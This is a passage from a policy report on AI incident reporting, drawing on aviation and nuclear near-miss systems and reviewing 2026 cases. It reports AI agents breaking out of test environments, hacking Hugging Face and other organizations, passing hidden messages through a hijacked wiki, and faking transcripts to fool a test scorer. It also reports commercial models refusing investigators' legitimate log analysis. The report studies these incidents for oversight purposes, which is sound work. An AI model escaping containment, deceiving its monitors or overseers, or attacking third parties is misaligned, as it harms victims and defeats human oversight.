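| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main effect on reporting or outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's amendment to SB 53 | Company proposal | Would cover some security breaches by models in training or evaluation |
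| California's September order | Executive order | Told agencies to recommend changes; put no new reporting duty on companies |
| California's November recommendations | Proposal | Would expand incident reporting and require independent oversight |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed into law | Set up a framework for independent verifiers and a registry of AI auditors |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill, not law | Would set expectations for reporting serious incidents |
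| MONITOR Act | Federal proposal, not law | Would require approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal discussion draft | Would place government evaluators inside AI companies |

### Near misses when models misbehave in tests

Near misses are hard to define when companies deliberately give models opportunities to misbehave. Schwab and colleagues report that in ten evaluation runs, the UK AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people. Attempts that the test environment blocked were presumably more common.

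Dixon and Frase's definition includes events in which someone or something intercepted the harm. Read literally, it could cover every attempt by an agent to open a forbidden connection, even if the firewall worked as intended. The AI Incident Database's editors usually leave out cases where a built-in safeguard prevented the harm. A law could do the same and require a report only when an agent gets past at least one barrier that should have stopped it.

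That rule would be easier to apply, but a company with five barriers would have to report each time an agent got past the first, while a company with only one would have nothing to report until the agent was out. Officials would have to know how many barriers each company had before comparing their numbers. The rule would also miss an agent that tried hundreds of ways to escape and failed, though those attempts may be more informative about the model than a single lucky escape.

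Arnold and Llerena propose letting an agency refine the definition by regulation. The agency could stop requiring reports of some events once they are well understood and therefore less informative. But the first definition still has to be clear. Wei and Heim describe how US carmakers exploited vague rules on safety defects by denying that defects existed or that they concerned safety. One carmaker later recalled vehicles for the problems investigators had identified.

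A list of specific reportable events seems the best place to start. Companies can tell fairly easily whether an agent reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be offline, disabled a monitor or copied a model's weights. The list would miss new kinds of failure, but voluntary reports could help catch those until the agency updated the list.

### The number of reports

Even with a good definition of a near miss, a reporting system could receive too many reports. At the highest ratio that Wei and Heim cite, a system that received 20 reports of harm a year would also receive 6,000 reports of near misses.

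Proponents would send only the most urgent cases to officials immediately. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for many of the others, which companies could anonymize and combine. They would also allow phased reports, as the EU does, when a full report would interfere with the response to an incident. By contrast, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* suggests deadlines ranging from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the most benign, because its method for detecting when a type of incident enters a new phase needs reports in close to real time.

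Combining reports by cause would also reduce the load. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that the EU's rules for technology failures in finance already group related incidents with the same root cause. Under a similar rule, Anthropic's 20 visa applications could have been covered in one report. Wei and Heim describe another approach from pesticide reporting, where local, state and national systems form a chain and each level can pass on only what is useful more widely.

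The drawback of combining reports is that the company decides which events belong together. If it groups 400 break-out attempts under "configuration errors", a reader cannot tell whether 50 of them involved a new way of getting past a monitor. Officials would need the power to examine the logs behind a sample of the combined reports, which is another reason to require companies to preserve those logs.

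### Who could investigate

Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that regulators may lack the expertise to analyse AI incidents in depth. When they wrote in 2025, no dedicated, secure system existed for sharing material as sensitive as an agent's reasoning. Wei and Heim add that the field has not agreed on how to investigate incidents.

One answer is to bring in outside specialists, as OpenAI did when it let METR investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Arnold and Llerena think third-party auditors would be well placed to investigate, and California's two new laws on verifiers and auditors could increase their number. Ezell and colleagues suggest giving investigators access at the company's offices or through specially built connections to the model. They note that the British and American government institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release, so governments have some experience working with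 unreleased systems.

Finding people who are both skilled and independent will be harder. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, says California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI. Since working on that report, Michael Chen has joined OES, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has joined Anthropic and Dean Ball has joined OpenAI. Moves like these bring expertise into government, but an investigator may have recently worked for the company under investigation, or may hope to work there. An investigation agency would need rules on conflicts of interest from the start.

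Even skilled investigators may fail to find the cause of an incident. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI could only suggest that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, might have caused the problem together. A model's written reasoning also does not always accurately describe how it reached its decision. Investigators are more likely to establish what the agent did, which barriers failed, when staff noticed and who had approved the test. Those findings would often be enough to prevent a repeat, even if nobody could explain the model's behavior.

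## The case for confidential, no-blame reporting, from aviation and nuclear power

Investigators learn much more when the people who made a mistake are willing to describe it. Aviation and nuclear power began encouraging this after disasters that earlier warnings might have prevented. In both industries, people can report their mistakes to an organization that has no power to punish them, while a separate regulator enforces the rules. Supporters of confidential reporting want a similar system for AI.

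### NASA's reporting system for aviation

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots, but there was no system for getting such details to pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

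The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in May 1975. But the FAA can also fine pilots and suspend their certificates. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, quotes the FAA as recognizing that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program". The FAA therefore asked NASA to run it, since NASA had researchers who studied human error in flight and had no power over anyone's certificate. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on April 15, 1976, with FAA funding.

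Pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others can report anything from a confusing chart to their own rule violations. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days and decide how urgent it is. They combine reports of the same event into one record and may phone the reporter to clarify details. NASA then returns the top of the form, which has the reporter's name and address, as proof of filing. Analysts remove all other identifying details, add selected reports to a public database and destroy the originals. After that, NASA could not identify the reporter even if another agency asked. By the time it had collected 1.4 million reports, NASA said it had never revealed a reporter's identity.

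The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone, but it may learn of the same violation in another way, for example from radar. It can then put the violation on record. However, it will not impose a fine or suspend the person's certificate if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the person is unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation in an enforcement action in the previous five years.
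- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they learned of it or should have.

The programme does not cover accidents or crimes, so a pilot cannot gain protection by reporting one. The deadline gives pilots a reason to report quickly, before they know whether anyone else has noticed the mistake.

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. By April 2026 it had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 safety alerts, roughly one for every 280. After an alert about a taxiway at Los Angeles, for example, the airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that was hard to see in bad weather. NASA could not have ordered the change, because ASRS has no authority to correct the hazards it finds.

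The volume of reports has also been a burden. InvestigateWest, a nonprofit newsroom, found some years ago that staff fully processed only about 20% of reports and that the programme's funding had been flat since 1997. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* cautions that NASA does not verify the reports it receives. The reports are useful for spotting hazards, but they cannot show how often a hazard occurs.

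### Mandatory reports and investigations without blame

ASRS supplements other reporting systems, some of which are compulsory. In the United States, aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of accidents and certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight, and must file a written report on an accident within 10 days. In the EU, pilots, controllers and other staff must report many types of occurrence within 72 hours. Their employer then has 72 hours to inform the national authority, and normally three months to complete its analysis. EU law also forbids employers to punish staff for what they report, except in cases such as wilful misconduct or gross negligence.

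Accident investigators work under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Annex 13 makes prevention the sole objective of an investigation and rules out assigning blame or liability. Courts and regulators can still pursue those who broke the law, but only in separate proceedings. The NTSB follows this model. It establishes the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, which the FAA and the airlines can decline to make.

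Under Annex 13, countries should also publish a final report, within a year if possible. But the aviation magazine Airways cites Flight Safety Foundation figures showing that investigators had released final reports on only about 58% of the airline accidents from 2020 to 2024, and about 41% of the fatal ones. Aviation has decades of practice and still often fails to publish what it has learned, so an AI investigation agency would need a firm publication deadline.

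### Reporting at nuclear plants

Operators of American nuclear plants must report events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the same agency that licenses and inspects their reactors and can fine them. The reporting deadlines, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, depend on the type of event.

| Deadline | Examples of what a plant must report |
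|---|---|
| 1 hour | A declared emergency; a departure from the plant's technical specifications that the rules permit in an emergency |
| 4 hours | A shutdown that the technical specifications require; an unplanned activation of the system that shuts down a running reactor; a safety event about which the plant plans a news release |
| 8 hours | Serious degradation of the plant's main safety barriers; a condition that could have stopped a system from cooling the reactor or containing radioactive material; a major loss of emergency communications |

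NRC guidance gives two reasons for this speed: the agency may have to act at once to protect the public, and it needs accurate information if people are already worried. During an event, the plant must also immediately report any behaviour "that is not understood". A similar rule would suit AI, since a developer often cannot explain what an agent did until long after the first deadline.

A nuclear plant's technical specifications are the limits within which it must operate. If staff depart from them in an emergency, they must tell the government within an hour, even if the departure was lawful and sensible. A similar departure at an AI company would be a governance incident, but no AI law sets a comparable deadline for a company that departs from its safety framework.

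The eight-hour rule covers some near misses, since it applies to conditions that "could have prevented" a safety system from working. To limit the number of reports, the rule exempts the failure of a single component if backup equipment in the same system was available to do the job. An AI law could likewise exempt cases where an agent got past one barrier but an equivalent barrier remained. But this works only if the barriers fail independently. If a developer uses two copies of the same model to monitor an agent, a trick that works on one copy will probably work on the other.

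For many of these events, the plant must also send the NRC a written report within 60 days under a companion rule, 10 CFR 50.73. The report describes the cause, the safety consequences, the planned repairs and any similar events at the same plant. The NRC publishes these reports, so other operators can read them. AI incident reports submitted to California and New York, by contrast, are exempt from public records laws.

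The NRC has had to adjust its reporting thresholds several times. Its *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) cut back reports on events with little or no safety significance. In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade group, petitioned the NRC to drop immediate notification for all non-emergency events at operating reactors. The agency agreed to consider the issue, according to its *Elimination of Immediate Notification Requirements for Nonemergency Events* (2021), but the four-hour and eight-hour notification rules were still in force in July 2026. AI regulators should probably expect to revise their first list of reportable events too, even if they draft it well.

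The nuclear industry also rates the severity of events on a common scale, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES). It runs from 1 to 7, and each level is about ten times as severe as the one below. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Three Mile Island was a level 5, and Chernobyl and Fukushima were level 7. An event that releases no radiation can still reach level 3 if few safeguards remain. On an equivalent scale for AI, an event in which an agent got through every barrier but one would rate well above zero, even if the agent did no damage.

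National regulators exchange more detailed reports through a system run jointly by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA). The agencies restrict access to the reports so that regulators can be frank about what went wrong, and they publish summaries of the main lessons. A country can therefore learn from an incident at a foreign plant without the plant's operator having to report to that country's government. Singapore's proposed AI reporting channel could work similarly.

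Operators can be more candid with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US utilities founded in December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident. INPO sends teams that include staff from other utilities to watch a plant's operators at work, then gives the plant a confidential grade. INPO cannot revoke a licence, but it shows the grades to the industry's chief executives, who do not want their peers to see them at the bottom. The industry's insurer also considers the grades when setting premiums. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could keep INPO's reports from the public because INPO had provided them voluntarily.

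### The warning from Davis-Besse

The United States had nuclear incident reporting before Three Mile Island, but it failed to get a crucial lesson to the people who needed it. On September 24, 1977, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost water flow to a steam generator. *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* is a first-hand account by Derivan, the plant's shift supervisor that day. With less heat leaving the reactor, the coolant warmed and expanded until the pressure opened a relief valve. The valve stuck open, and coolant kept escaping after the pressure had dropped. The reactor was running at low power, and after about 20 minutes the staff realized what had happened and stopped the leak. The core was not damaged.

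Babcock & Wilcox supplied the reactors at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island. Relief valves had stuck open at its plants nine times before the 1979 accident, but the company had not told its customers. One of its senior engineers warned that operators needed more precise instructions, but nobody followed up. Thirteen months later, on March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The operators did not realize that the reactor was losing coolant, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

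After the accident, two newspapers reported that Babcock & Wilcox's own analysis of the Davis-Besse event might have prevented the accident or made it much less severe if operators had received it in time. The NRC responded to those reports in a 1979 internal memo, *B&W Analyses of the September 24, 1977 Accident at Davis-Besse*.

More reports to the government would not necessarily have helped. The NRC already held vast amounts of information about plant operations, but it had no systematic way to look for patterns that might point to a basic problem. The lesson from Davis-Besse had to reach the manufacturer or the NRC, and then every plant with the same kind of valve, but it did not get past the first step. A useful report to California officials under SB 53 could also fail to reach the companies that need it.

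### Does reporting reduce accidents?

Flying is now so safe that the benefits of any one safety measure are hard to detect. Commercial airliners worldwide had an average of 110.2 accidents a year from 2020 to 2024, of which 11.8 were fatal, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026). If accidents happen at random and a new reporting system prevents one fatal accident a year, a researcher would need nearly 90 years of data from before the change and another 90 from after it to distinguish the effect from chance with 95% confidence. If the system prevented three a year, nine years on each side would be enough, but aircraft, training and air traffic control would all have changed in the meantime.

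Even the direction of the trend in fatal accidents can depend on which flights are counted. ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge* reports that the rate of fatal accidents fell in 2025, although total deaths rose. Broderick's *Aviation Safety's Toughest Challenge* reports that the rate rose according to IATA, the airlines' trade association, which counts a different set of flights.

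The best evidence for ASRS comes from the changes it contributed to. NASA says it contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential tasks and conversation during critical phases of flight, and helped originate the collision-avoidance system that airliners now carry. Both probably saved lives, but the FAA might have adopted them anyway, and NASA itself calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable".

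Some statistical evidence suggests that airlines learn from some near misses but not others. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) examined whether US airlines' accident records improved after different kinds of events between 1990 and 2007. They improved after accidents, whether the airline's own or another's, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear sign of serious danger. The study did not test confidential reporting, and airlines that take near misses seriously may be safer for other reasons. But it suggests that collecting reports of near misses is not enough, because someone also has to persuade companies that an apparently harmless event was dangerous.

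The FAA failed to recognize such a danger before January 29, 2025, when an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, the NTSB's chair, Homendy (2026), testified that pilots had filed 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport in one voluntary programme from February 2020 to October 2024. ASRS and several other systems contained more reports. After a near collision in the same area in 2013, local controllers had proposed moving or closing the helicopter route. The FAA did not adopt the proposal, and members of the controllers' group recalled getting little explanation.

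Much of the problem was how the FAA reviewed its data. An automated system flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and reviewers classified none of them as near midair collisions. They mostly checked whether anyone had broken the rules, and did not ask whether the route itself was dangerous. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) concludes that the FAA did not analyse the data sufficiently or act in time. An AI agency that treated each report mainly as a possible violation could easily make the same mistake.

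Helicopters regularly set off collision warnings in airliners, but the helicopter operators, who could have reduced the danger, were largely unaware of the warnings. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures. The NTSB has recommended that the FAA notify everyone involved in such events while the data still exist.

Voluntary reports also understated the number of close calls. Pilots filed about 18 a year in the programme mentioned above, while radar data show helicopters on two routes coming within 500 feet of airliners an average of about 67 times a year. Pilots in the helicopter's Army brigade filed no hazard reports in the year before the collision. Homendy notes that pilots in general tend not to report if it takes too much effort, if they fear the consequences or if they doubt that anything will change.

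Formal promises of protection don't always remove that fear. Controllers at the airport felt comfortable using their confidential system and had filed 520 reports in under 13 years. But some FAA staff feared retaliation for raising safety issues, and one specialist refused to speak to investigators until she had retired. The NTSB's board heard at its meeting that managers often discouraged reports because they "made the facility look bad", according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*.

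This makes trends in the number of reports hard to interpret, and a confidential system for AI would have the same problem. ASRS received 39% fewer reports in 2020 than in 2019, mainly because the pandemic had grounded so many aircraft. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* describes a recent fall in reports from members as encouraging, but says the foundation plans to check that "reporting fatigue" is not the cause. The foundation's *ACSF ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2026) says its data can show where risk is concentrated but not how much the risk has changed.

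There is good evidence that reporting systems find real hazards, but much weaker evidence that they reduce accidents. The Washington collision suggests that the main bottleneck can be analysis and follow-up. The number of reports an AI reporting system collects is therefore a poor measure of how well it works.

### How well the analogy fits AI

Defenders of the analogy can point out that other dangerous industries have tracked near misses for decades. Sidhu and colleagues found that mature high-risk fields routinely use this tracking to detect problems, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), from the state's expert working group, recommends a system for reporting adverse events because even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm. The report adds that existing regulators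 could deal with some of the problems the system uncovers without any new powers over AI.

TWA did not know what United knew about the approach to Dulles, and the operators at Three Mile Island did not know what Babcock & Wilcox knew about the valves. AI companies could similarly miss each other's warnings about test software that they all use.

But reports from AI companies would be harder to anonymize, because there are far fewer AI companies than pilots. In February 2026, ASRS received 4,695 reports from airline and air taxi pilots. Many of them fly the same routes in the same types of aircraft, so removing a name and a flight number usually conceals who wrote a report. With only the 5 to 15 companies that the drafters of the EU's code had in mind, anyone who followed the news could often guess which company an anonymous report was about. Outsiders would find it harder to identify the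 employee who filed it, but if only six people worked on the test it described, their manager could probably work out who it was.

INPO is a better model here because it doesn't depend on anonymity. Its members can know which plant made a mistake, since they have agreed to keep the information within the industry. A similar body for AI could let developers discuss each other's failures by name. The public would learn less, so such a body could not replace the reports companies owe to governments.

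Lessons spread more easily when companies use the same designs. A warning about the relief valve in Babcock & Wilcox reactors would be useful to every company that operates one. AI developers train models with their own data and methods, and a quirk of one company's model may not exist in another's. Models also change much faster than reactors. A warning about the mountain near Dulles is still useful after 50 years, but an AI developer may have replaced the model involved in an incident before the investigation ends.

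This objection is weaker for failures of containment and oversight. Companies use similar cloud services, open-source tools and monitoring methods, and these tend to outlast any one model. Agents at several companies broke out of test environments in 2026, so at least some dangerous behaviour occurs in models from different developers. An AI reporting system would probably be most useful if it focused on problems such as badly configured networks, ignored alerts and missing logs.

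Doubters can also argue that aviation and nuclear engineers understand their machines much better than AI developers do. NTSB investigators found that a helicopter crew member had pressed a microphone button for 0.8 seconds, which blocked most of the controller's instruction to pass behind the jet. People investigating an AI incident may have a complete log of what an agent did and still not know why.

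However, ASRS mostly collects accounts of human error, which psychologists cannot fully explain either. If staff at four companies reported that agents became more likely to bypass restrictions late in long tasks, developers could shorten the tasks or add checks while they looked for the cause. AI companies also have an advantage over the Army, which had no programme to monitor its helicopters' flight data. Software can log almost everything an agent does, so a company that keeps its logs can check whether staff report most of what happens.

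Finding a neutral recipient for reports may be harder for AI than it was for aviation in 1976. NASA (2021) describes itself as an "independent honest-broker", separate from the pilot's employer and from the regulator. The nearest equivalent in the US government is NIST, which already takes incident reports and doesn't regulate developers. But while a White House official is threatening companies with export controls, they may doubt that what they tell NIST will stay within NIST. The companies trust the Frontier Model Forum, but it belongs to the industry. A nonprofit evaluator such as METR is more independent, but it depends on companies for access.

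NASA's independence would not have been enough without the FAA's binding promise not to use the reports for punishment. The FAA could make that promise alone because it held most of the power to punish pilots. An AI company might face the European Commission and several state attorneys general and federal agencies over the same incident, and each would have to make the same promise. The safe harbors that GovAI wants to pilot could cover some of these authorities, but probably not all at first.

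AI also lacks the licences that give the older systems much of their force. The FAA's waiver is valuable to a pilot because the FAA could otherwise suspend the certificate that the pilot needs to work. AI engineers don't need a certificate. They have more reason to fear dismissal, which a regulator's waiver would not prevent. The EU's ban on punishing aviation staff for their reports would be a better rule to copy. California's whistleblower protections may do little for an engineer who wants to admit their own mistake.

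A nuclear regulator can refuse or suspend a company's licence to operate. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island doubted that all electric utilities had the expertise to run a nuclear plant, and recommended that companies have to meet higher management standards before getting a licence. INPO can't suspend licences itself, but it benefits from the NRC's power to do so, because utilities know that the NRC may step in if they ignore bad grades. California and New York can fine AI developers, but neither requires a licence to train a model. An AI version of INPO would therefore have no licensing regulator to turn to if a developer ignored its lowest grade. Insurers might provide some of the missing pressure if they used the grades to set premiums.

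Competition between companies is perhaps the biggest difference between nuclear power and AI. Most American utilities in 1979 had regional monopolies, so a plant manager who explained a failure to a neighbouring utility was not helping a competitor. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers, and a full account of why a model misbehaved could reveal how the company trained it. Competitors can still cooperate on safety, as airlines do. Airlines compete hard on price and routes, but a crash frightens passengers away from all of them.

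AI companies have some of the same shared interest. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California began work on stricter rules that would also apply to OpenAI's competitors. A much worse incident at any one company could bring tighter controls on all of them, as utilities feared when they set up INPO. However, the utilities acted only after the Three Mile Island accident made the threat obvious. AI companies already share some warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, but it is unclear whether they would let each other inspect their worst failures without a similar shock.

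A confidential channel for individual staff would need much less cooperation between companies. An engineer could use it to report having given an agent the wrong permissions, or having dismissed an alert that turned out to be real. ASRS was designed to collect ordinary human mistakes like these, which are often easier to fix than a model's behaviour. The body running the channel could combine similar reports from different companies and leave out details of how anyone trains a model. The channel would still need a law that stops employers from punishing the engineer. Companies would also need a separate duty to report serious incidents, just as aviation authorities must be told about a crash whether or not the pilot reports to ASRS.

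## How the AI incidents of 2026 were found, classified and reported

The incidents of 2026 are the first real test of the four views. Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all broke out of tests or did things on the internet that nobody had asked for. The company was first to notice some of the incidents, the victim was first to notice others, and outside researchers were first to notice one.

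### The Hugging Face break-in

In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability got out of their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face to cheat on the test. Hugging Face noticed first, using its own AI-assisted monitoring. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement and told the public on July 16. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to an autonomous AI agent, but the company did not know whose it was, so it could not contact the developer.

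Hugging Face also had trouble investigating. The safeguards on commercial AI models blocked requests to analyse the attack logs because they could not distinguish investigators from hackers, so staff ran an openly available model on their own servers instead.

OpenAI had several earlier warnings. The dates below come mostly from two documents OpenAI published on August 26, a technical report and the post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

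| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security alert led staff to the hacking test; on-call staff advised that it could continue |
| July 5 | After an outage, security staff opened an incident and began closing the routes they knew about |
| July 7 | Hacking tests resumed |
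| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | A new alert at OpenAI led staff to stop the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion and told Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI told the public |

A failure to escalate warning signs contributed to the break-in. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know how extensively the agents were communicating, although an internal team had seen signs of it in late May. The leaders fixed the flaws they knew about and let the tests resume. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner to some early signs, and said in August that it was still reviewing how it handles such incidents.

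In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the activity on OpenAI's own network, but OpenAI acknowledged in the same statement that Hugging Face had already found and stopped the break-in. Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the Republican chair and senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, sent OpenAI a letter asking for a briefing and objecting that it had "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time" (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026).

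The first statement was also incomplete. A week later OpenAI added that the agents had used four accounts on other companies' services during the incident, and a few more during other tests. Fortune (2026) contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page report with the seven bullet points that OpenAI published alongside it. OpenAI's full account came about five weeks after it made the connection. In effect, OpenAI reported in phases, with no rule for what each phase should contain. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement, since its chief executive believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

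### What METR investigated

OpenAI let two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spend six days at its offices between late July and mid-August examining part of the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent each other, and on about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents. METR found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

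OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and chose the period it covered, June 26 to July 13. Nearly everything METR read dated from July 7 or later. That period left out the first warnings in May and the agents' later activity inside OpenAI's network. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by the Redwood contractor, lists other questions that the agreement excluded: how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in went, and how well OpenAI investigated and responded.

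METR therefore studied the agents' conduct but not the company's. Most of what the public knows about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. GovAI's complaint that voluntary investigations leave important questions open fits this case well.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. METR said on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

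METR admits in a footnote that its staff knew their report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their judgment calls during drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, and the admission makes them easier to trust. But any investigator who needs a company's consent will feel the same pressure, unlike the NTSB, which does not depend on an airline's invitation.

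METR wants deeper access in future. According to The Decoder, it thinks a thorough investigation requires the ability to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. It also thinks narrower early investigations can be useful for establishing basic facts quickly. The Hugging Face report is a good example, since it came out within seven weeks of the break-in, while aviation investigators often take more than a year.

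### California's answer

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials concluded the break-in did not meet SB 53's threshold. Three of the law's four kinds of incident clearly did not apply, because nobody died or was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks the governor should have chosen Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it.

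The fourth kind of incident, deception that subverts a developer's controls or monitoring, is harder to rule out. METR found that agents had researched ways to falsify their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained faked output, all of it small in scale. SB 53 exempts deception in tests designed to elicit it, but this test was designed to measure hacking.

California's answer is still defensible. Greenblatt writes that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Their deception was mostly aimed at the test's automated scorer, which may not count as part of OpenAI's monitoring. The deception would also have to show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and reasonable people could disagree about whether a few clumsy trials of a faking method show this.

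The timing is more troubling. If OpenAI discovered the incident on July 20, a report to California would have been due by August 4. By then METR's team had made only the first of its three visits, so OpenAI would have had to decide whether its agents' deception met the legal test before METR had finished studying it. Arnold and Llerena had warned of this problem.

### The EU's inquiries and the research exemption

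GovAI notes that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI also sent the European Commission a report on a separate case, in which its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to each other. Outside researchers found the wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that OpenAI confirmed the case on September 5 and that, according to Reuters, OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks.

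The Commission would not say when that report arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI met the AI Act's standard of reporting "without undue delay". OpenAI may not have had to report at all, because the agents stole nothing and did no measurable harm, and so none of the deadlines in the Code of Practice clearly applies.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but by October the AI Office had found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said such requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

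*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could begin in December or slip to January. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organizations based in the EU. Its spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies.

The companies may have a strong defence, because Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Küsters, 2026), an analysis for the think tank cep, argues that this exemption probably puts the break-in outside the reporting rules. The test was internal, the main model was unreleased, and Article 55's reporting duty applies to providers of models already on the market. Küsters considers the gap structural, because companies run their most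 demanding tests before release.

However, people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Recital 115 of the Act also mentions incidents caused by a model's development. In addition, Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, rather than the unreleased model, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the European market, the exemption is much harder to apply to its share.

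Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but that probably won't help the Commission much. This term covers tests that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory, and neither company planned to test its agents on third parties' servers.

If the exemption covers these cases, EU law will not require companies to report incidents from tests in which they switch off a model's safeguards to see what it can do. The Commission could still ask companies to report such incidents voluntarily. Küsters suggests that it clarify the matter through the Code of Practice, guidance on Article 55 or a separate mechanism.

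### Anthropic's widening search

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), dated July 30, describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during tests of hacking ability. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they could go online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environment.

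Anthropic began the review on July 23 and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By July 24 it had identified all three incidents, and on July 27 it notified Irregular and the three organizations. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything, although the earliest incidents dated from April and one victim's production data had been exposed.

Anthropic's first count missed a fourth incident, from January, because it had overlooked a set of transcripts. In September it published the results of a much wider search, covering 481 million transcripts. The total remained four, all in the same partner's tests, and Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The wider search is reassuring about this type of failure, but an official who had closed the file on July 30 would have recorded the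 wrong number of incidents and the wrong start date.

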